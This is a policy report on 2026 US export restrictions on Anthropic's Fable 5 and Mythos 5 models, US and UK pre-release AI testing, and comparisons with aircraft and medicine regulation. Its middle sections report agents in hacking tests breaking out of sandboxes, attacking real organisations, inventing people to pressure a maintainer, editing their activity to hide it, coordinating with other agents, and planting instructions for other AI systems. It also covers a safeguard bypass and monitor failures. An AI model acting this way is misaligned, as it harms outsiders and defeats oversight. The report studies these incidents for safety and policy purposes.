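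The order also set up a voluntary review. Developers could give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. These partners are companies, agencies or countries approved to use a model that is closed to others. Even a trusted ally might therefore get access to a model a month after the US government. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence to release models.

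A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and brief other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials responsible. The halt came amid concern that models like Mythos could help people launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

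The halt had critics in the president's own party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross that open findings benefit other researchers and asked him to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He said its reports on security holes in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He also supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together, so he did not accept that giving a security agency a larger role required secrecy.

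### The June directive

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. The American government and the AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release.

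On 11 June Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to The Next Web's summary, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had run the model against their own networks as an exercise and that it had found weaknesses within hours. The official did not say that it had exploited them that quickly. Warner used the story to argue for mandatory testing before release, so he was treating it as a safety problem.

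Meanwhile, officials had learned of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in three phone calls that the bypass was not serious enough for that, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

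At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This June directive covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

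Anthropic could not tell in that time which of its users were foreign. Signing up requires an email address but no passport, and anyone can disguise their location with commercial software. So the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds that the directive did not stop an American from asking the model a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

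The government gave several reasons, which call for different remedies. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) blamed the bypass and said the model had to stay locked down until the government hardened its own national security systems. The official did not mention the NSA exercise, but the comment suggests that officials had it in mind. The Washington Examiner also reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5.

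A safeguard bypass is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so the obvious remedy is a better safeguard. If one partner leaks, the remedy is to remove that partner. A ban on all foreigners makes sense as a way to give defenders at home time to catch up, but that means treating allied governments as rivals to stay ahead of. The directive made no exception for the British testers who had helped check the safeguards.

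Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), calling the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. It had received only verbal evidence, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent process.

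Later tests supported Anthropic's technical point. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders could check it, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter backing its position. The government published no evidence against it. The tests don't rule out that the next bypass might unlock far more, and Anthropic itself expected that somebody would eventually find one that did.

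### Can using a model count as exporting it?

The directive relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export regulation also lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Officials deliver this notice privately in an "is informed" letter, which they had often used to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

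To cover ordinary users of Fable 5, the government needed to argue that the model was controlled technology and that answering a question over the internet released that technology. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. On this argument, a Canadian engineer in San Francisco who was not a permanent resident would need a licence, as would a customer in Toronto.

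The deemed export rule was well established, but the rest of the argument was new. The clearest example of AI technology is a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers. The Biden administration had put some weights under export control, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025. Fable 5's users sent text and got text back, and never received the weights.

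Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if it involved no transfer of technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that those opinions were still on the department's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

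The department could still point to distillation, in which a foreign laboratory asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, giving a foreigner access might count as release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing the model with ordinary software. The deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, reconstruct something like the source code from them.

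Before Lutnick's letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered another legal theory in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might be controlled information. This was one reason he called the government's legal basis plausible. But the theory fits dangerous answers better than recipes and translations, and the letter restricted the models as a whole.

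The choice of provision also matters for allies, because the military intelligence rule concerns a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government some factual basis for worrying about those countries, but found no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. A directive limited to the listed countries would not have covered British and European testers, at least on paper. Anthropic might still have shut everyone out at first, because it could not sort its users quickly.

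Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier, but it had also preserved agencies' powers under other laws, so Lutnick could require a licence without formally contradicting it. Four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to ask him for the technical evidence and the criteria for lifting the ban. They also asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities and whether he had followed the public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew it a week later.

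### How the restrictions ended

The withdrawal came in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number at more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic, so access now depended more on employer than on nationality. French engineers at approved American companies could use the model, but not French officials defending their government's networks. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

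On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

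Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers did not share the alarm that had led to the directive.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
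|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, under the directive | Americans and permanent residents; other people only with a licence | The same, among Glasswing partners |
| 12 June, in practice | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organizations and their foreign staff |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | US organizations; Anthropic still discussing foreign partners with the government |

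The last row shows that lifting the legal ban did not fully restore the earlier position. Anthropic had largely chosen its own foreign partners in April, but in July it was coordinating with Washington over which of them could return. Officials had reportedly objected to one of those partners, a South Korean telecommunications company that they considered too close to China.

The 2026 controls lasted eighteen days, far less than the twelve years Britain waited. On the day they ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, but the models, unlike plutonium in 1946, had paying customers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. The legal form also mattered. The McMahon Act was a statute that Congress had to amend, while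 Lutnick could end his directive with a letter and impose another just as quickly.

The bypass report was the immediate trigger for the directive. Within four days of the release, officials learned of the report, asked for a pause, were refused and sent the letter. It is less clear that the bypass alone would have been enough. Anthropic's poor relations with the administration may have made a compromise less likely, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the ban as proof that he had been right to drop the company.

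Transformer describes a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, so a security agency did not simply take over. It reports that the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff later pressed Commerce to reopen access. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its findings had little effect on the decision.

### Limits without an incident: GPT-5.6 and the August framework

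In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Nobody had publicly reported a bypass, and OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the June directive. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the government was now handling all models that capable this way. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

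OpenAI complied with the government's request on 26 June, although the government had issued no licence requirement and cited no export law. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, and he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later.

The GPT-5.6 release is the best available check on what the bypass caused. OpenAI had a better relationship with the administration and no public failure to explain, yet its model also went first to a closed list. By then, high capability was apparently enough for the government to seek restrictions. The bypass and the quarrel over it better explain why Anthropic's restriction came after release, without warning, and as a ban on foreigners. The comparison is imperfect because the Anthropic affair may have made officials more cautious about GPT-5.6 and OpenAI more willing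 to accept restrictions.

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the early August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. AI agents had broken into real companies by then, but those attacks cannot have prompted the framework, because the order had set its subject and timetable in June.

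The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and only participating companies would get the details. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The June order gave reason to expect that part of the process would be classified, but it did not require officials to keep the general rules secret too. Without those rules, the AISI cannot tell whether its tests measure the same things as the American ones, and a foreign regulator has no basis for mutual recognition.

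### What foreign testers and the public lost

Foreign testers lost little working time to the June directive itself. The AISI had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the legal ban lasted 18 days. The European Union fared worse. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June, and the directive took that access away days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

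The greater harm was that access became less reliable. Foreign institutes had depended on the goodwill of American companies, and now they also depended on a government that could cut them off in an afternoon. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Countries that agree are likely to build separate testing regimes. The G7 also discussed a trusted partners scheme that month, which suggested a move towards a closed group. Britain later lost its early access for a time as well.

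Anthropic's commitments after the affair also favoured the American government. The company promised designated American agencies expanded early access to its models and safeguards, computing power for their tests, and prompt notice of serious bypasses. It hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but made no comparable promise to any foreign institute. Pre-release testing in the United States was therefore strengthened during the same weeks that it became less certain elsewhere.

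Excluding the British would also deprive Washington of a second set of test results from a team larger than its own. The AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. The companies' documents for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have found others that nobody listed, especially in classified work.

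The effect on public evidence was uneven. CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models, but they had become narrower. In July it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the joint test of a Chinese model, and it has also published a long assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although under the administration's own AI plan it was supposed to study them and publish where appropriate. CAISI's director had resigned in July after three months in the job.

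In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly published pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the summer of 2026 their joint public work was on Kimi K3, which its developer, Moonshot AI, was about to let anyone download anyway.

The AI Security Institute kept publishing its own cyber results that July, including tests of GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its April report on Mythos Preview also remained public. People outside Washington therefore relied heavily on a British institute for independent government evidence about the most capable American models, and that institute depended on American companies, and increasingly the American government, for access.

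## When a test itself causes the incident: the summer of 2026 and Britain's early access

In late July 2026, an agent tried to deceive strangers on the internet during one of AISI's tests. Five weeks later, Anthropic launched a new model without letting the institute test it first. The evidence points more towards a White House policy of testing American models before any foreign government did than towards punishment for the July incident. That policy was taking shape before the incident.

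### Tests that reached real targets

All of that summer's incidents began in tests of hacking skill and involved agents, which are models connected to tools so they can work through many steps on their own.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that when the company later deleted the board, the agents built another.

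OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search more than 141,000 of its own test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that three models had got into the systems of three organizations, the first in April. The models did not have to escape to reach the internet, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it, had misunderstood each other and left the environment connected. The models had been told they had no connection. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after it recognized that its target was not part of the exercise.

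In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that it had previously missed. It was collecting records for METR, a research organization it had asked to investigate independently. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models also reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that their targets were real, and were willing to do harm to finish a task.

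### AISI's incident

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been comparing a new simulated network with an existing one by having seven models try to solve a challenge on them. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organizations outside the exercise. It counts 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

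| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted instructions meant to manipulate other AI systems.

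AISI found no real-world harm. It ended every run within an hour of the alert, published its account on 4 August, and told GitHub, the American platform where much of the activity had taken place. But it also said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided, because people's caution had stopped the agents and no technical barrier would have.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one run in five, but that isn't a reliable estimate of its general rate. The runs weren't independent, since one agent left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had set up. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour was under other conditions, or when the agent understood that it was affecting the real world.

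Even so, AISI saw an attempt to hide evidence and coordination between agents within four days. Anthropic's much larger search had found neither with the same model in the four incidents from its own tests. This is a good argument for having more than one laboratory test a model, although the set-ups differed, so it does not mean that AISI's testers were better.

AISI blamed itself for several mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, a risk it had judged acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess quickly enough as models improved. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came afterwards from general security monitoring. An error in some of the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These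 mistakes explain only part of the behaviour, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended and still went beyond that scope.

The institute said it would build finer controls on network traffic, require a reason each time it granted internet access, and add monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It also planned to check that tasks were solvable and audit past evaluations for similar behaviour. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in its cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

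### Why realistic tests are dangerous

AISI wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with these models, so it allowed internet access and switched off the filters that block hacking. It also needed a hard task, because the best models already solved most expert-level exercises. These three choices made the test more informative but also more dangerous. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents.

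Sealing the test off is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. Without the internet, an agent cannot fetch tools that a real attacker would have, so the test may understate what the model can do. A sealed environment can also fail, as OpenAI's did. And a simulation may not show how a model would treat real people. Anthropic ran its newer models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. The models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company was cautious about how far the results applied to the real world.

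Live monitoring is a partial solution. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, pointed out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents broke out, Anthropic's and Meta's tests had internet access by accident, and AISI allowed access on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organization Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but agreed that monitoring should have been running from the start.

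Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour when the company recreated the incidents. A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Stopping a run early also prevents testers from learning what the agent would have managed next.

A government institute faces a harder version of this problem than a company does. When AISI tests an American model, it may cause harm in a third country with a product it didn't build. AISI also depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, and each accident gives the developer or its government a reason to refuse it.

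The first responses were cooperative. Anthropic thanked AISI for its leadership on the incident, and OpenAI promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other companies to discuss safer methods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. Anthropic also paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It had resumed them by 31 August, when Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what the company now asked of every organization that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

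Testers should run cyber evaluations in a hardened environment with no internet access by default, and first have the model try to break out of it under close supervision. They should confirm that the challenge is solvable, state what is off limits, and monitor each run live. Anthropic also advises testers to use the instruction "You should not access the internet" rather than the claim "You do not have internet access", which may be false and give the model a reason to treat real systems as fake.

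These rules applied to testers in any country, which made them the closest thing to a common international standard to come out of the incidents. They also gave Anthropic a say in how a government tests its product. If an evaluation needs internet access, Anthropic works with the tester to decide whether they can reliably catch and stop a run that goes out of scope. This is a sensible precaution after July, but a developer could use the same condition to delay a test it disliked.

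### Mythos 5.1 launches without a British test

The next day, 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of American organizations. AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch. The *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and that comparable American organizations did get access. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

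The Cabinet Office did not criticize Anthropic. Its spokesperson told ITPro that the institute was still working closely with the company and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the previous week, before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

AISI had previously had access to Anthropic's systems during development. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Anthropic said in 2025 that it gave government researchers its systems at several stages, along with early safeguards and internal security information, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings.

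The timing was especially unfortunate because Mythos 5.1 replaced the model that had misbehaved in AISI's laboratory. The institute could have given the new model the same challenge and compared the results. Instead, the public had to rely on Anthropic's comparison. In a simulation based on the company's own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

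### When the White House made its request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior administration official said the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The stated aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models.

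Accounts of the date conflict. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, puts the decision in late September and says that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 afterwards. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, also dates the order to September and says it prompted the restriction.

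That sequence is impossible. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, and the press was reporting AISI's exclusion by the 10th. If the White House caused the exclusion, it must have made its wishes known in August or earlier. This timing is consistent with Stan's account, in which Mythos 5.1 is a sign that Anthropic had already complied.

Officials probably had a standing policy that they applied launch by launch, and Politico learned of it when it reached the models of 22 September, as the official's words suggest. The White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June, and by mid-July both companies needed government approval to admit partners to their restricted programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disputed that. Anthropic said in its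 announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was coordinating with the government to admit more "domestic and international partners".

The policy could also have come from the August testing framework, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released that framework.

The White House reportedly asked for American testing to come first, not for a permanent ban. That could explain why AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release even though Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at about the same time. If American testers finished with GPT-6 Astra early, OpenAI could have given it to AISI and still met the request. The June executive order had already proposed a similar head start for the government. Under such a rule, Britain would still have time for an early test if the American review ended weeks before launch, but not if it ran up to launch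 day.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI test it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | Yes, its safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | About the start of September | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Apparently |

### Why Britain lost access

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it withheld Mythos 5.1. The July incident could have led to the decision, either because the company stopped trusting AISI or because the pause in outside cyber tests left too little time before the launch.

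The organizations' later actions make a loss of trust seem unlikely. Anthropic praised AISI in August and reviewed its records of the incident, and the two published their analyses on the same day in October. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the incident, in which an OpenAI model had also played a small part.

The pause is a better explanation. Anthropic announced only one day before the launch that outside cyber tests had resumed, and AISI was rebuilding its own methods at the time. But the pause covered only cyber tests, so it does not explain why AISI got no early access for other work, such as testing safeguards against biological misuse. American organizations got the model despite the pause. The pause also ended in August, so it cannot explain a White House request covering models launched on 22 September.

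The model's sensitivity explains even less. Mythos 5.1 can do cyber and biological research that Anthropic blocks in the public version, and only selected American organizations could use it. But as Ticong pointed out, Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organizations, and AISI still tested it. The September request also reportedly covered Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which were not limited to a few American partners. AISI had also already handled versions with reduced safeguards.

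Most of the evidence fits the explanation that the White House wanted to test first. An official stated this as policy, a British official confirmed the request, and similar restrictions began before AISI's test went wrong. It also explains why the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, even though it had caused no incident. ENISA's lack of access is weaker evidence, however, because it had never had the kind of early access that Britain had.

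The incidents may still have contributed indirectly. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the request in the context of White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. Agents that break into real companies are a strong reason to secure American networks before sharing a model with anyone. If officials reasoned that way, OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents would have mattered as much as AISI's, and Britain would have lost access because the models alarmed officials, regardless of what its own testers had done.

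A few documents could settle much of this. The most useful would be the dated request, because if officials first made it before 25 July, AISI's incident cannot have caused it. Anthropic's correspondence with the institute in August would show whether the company offered access on its new conditions and whether AISI had time to meet them. The dates of the American and British tests of GPT-6 Astra would show whether the Americans went first. Evidence of whether Irregular kept its access to Anthropic's unreleased models would also help. Irregular's environments were involved in incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if Anthropic let Irregular test Mythos 5.1 and refused AISI, it was probably not punishing AISI for the July incident.

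### Washington changes its mind

On 11 October, after Britain had gone about six weeks without assured access, the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give AISI early access without trouble from Washington, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and says the decision covered Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

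Lobbying may not have been the only reason Britain regained access. Two days earlier, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration's attitude to AI safety was changing more generally. If the summer's incidents contributed to that change, they may have done more to restore British access than to end it. No published evidence separates the incidents' effect from Narayan's. Britain does not seem to have regained access by keeping quiet about regulation, since Narayan was due to argue the next day that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

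AISI appears to have used its restored access. Its December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, includes results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November. This strongly suggests that AISI tested the model before launch, though it could have tested an early version afterwards. The results don't show whether American testers still had to go first.

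Analysts had disagreed about what the September exclusion meant. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called it a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. He saw the exclusion as a loss for others as well as Britain, and AISI's discovery in July supports that view.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, thought the exclusion was "just the start of what is to come". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and might see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Washington reversed the exclusion a month later, which counts against his prediction but less against his reasoning, since Britain gained no right to keep its access.

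Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued instead that governments should make independent testing mandatory, because an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". A mandate would deal with a company that refuses by its own choice, but it would be less effective when the company's own government has asked it to refuse, because the company would have to disobey one government or the other. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to American organizations, so a British law covering models offered in Britain would not have applied to it.

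## When regulators stop accepting each other's tests: aircraft, medicines and AI models

Britain and the United States argued in the autumn of 2026 about who could test a model first. Even if every ally had early access, each government might still repeat the others' tests because it could not rely on them. Mutual recognition of tests would avoid this duplication. Regulators of aircraft and medicines have long faced this problem, and in both fields a disaster led them to insist on their own checks.

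### What an authority must know before it relies on another

A regulator can accept just the test data from another country, or it can accept that country's decision as well. Since 1981, OECD members have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimated in 2019 that accepting each other's data saves governments and companies about €300 million a year. It also spares animals from repeated experiments.

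Accepting another regulator's decision takes more trust. The authority has to know how its counterpart tests, and whether the counterpart's staff are skilled enough to notice a fault and independent enough to report it. It also has to know that they examined the same product that is sold in its own country.

Regulators can take a long time to establish whether they can rely on each other's inspections. In 1998 the United States and the European Community agreed to accept each other's inspections of drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first had to judge whether each member state's inspectors were as good as its own, and the work stalled. The two sides revised the agreement in 2017, and the FDA accepted the last of the 28 national inspectorates in July 2019.

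Duplicated testing costs money and delays useful products, but a second test can catch faults that the first one missed. Suppose two institutes each miss a certain fault one time in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. If they use the same method, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second test adds much less. Accepting another regulator's test therefore gives up some protection in return for speed, which is a bad trade if the first tester is weak.

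### The 737 MAX: a joint inquiry and separate decisions

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both cases a flight-control function called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high.

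Europe had relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to check the design. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the certification, and the other authority concentrates on selected parts. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approved the MAX in March 2017, the same month as the FAA.

Foreign authorities still followed the FAA after the Lion Air crash, when it told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 the FAA estimated internally that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but the public did not learn of this until a congressional hearing a year later.

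After the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019, other regulators stopped waiting for the FAA to act. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, the same day the FAA told other authorities that it was airworthy. Europe followed on 12 March. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
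|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021; Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | 27 January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | 18 November 2020 |

The second crash very probably caused this break, since the same authorities had deferred to the FAA over the same defect less than five months earlier. China's case is less clear because it was in a trade dispute with the United States and was developing a competing airliner, which might help explain why it was the first to ground the aircraft and waited longest to clear it to fly again. Those motives do not explain why Britain, Australia and the EU also grounded it before the United States did.

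The FAA then invited foreign authorities to examine its work through the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The reviewers reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The FAA had delegated much of that work to Boeing employees, and the reviewers found signs that some of them had faced undue pressure. Europe's reliance on the FAA was therefore also reliance on Boeing, perhaps more than Europe realized.

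Europe set its own conditions before these findings came out. In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would decide itself whether to approve Boeing's design changes, and that it would carry out a broader review of the aircraft. It also wanted a sufficient understanding of both accidents and adequate training for pilots. European test pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. Some joint work continued, and that same month American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities evaluated the new pilot training together.

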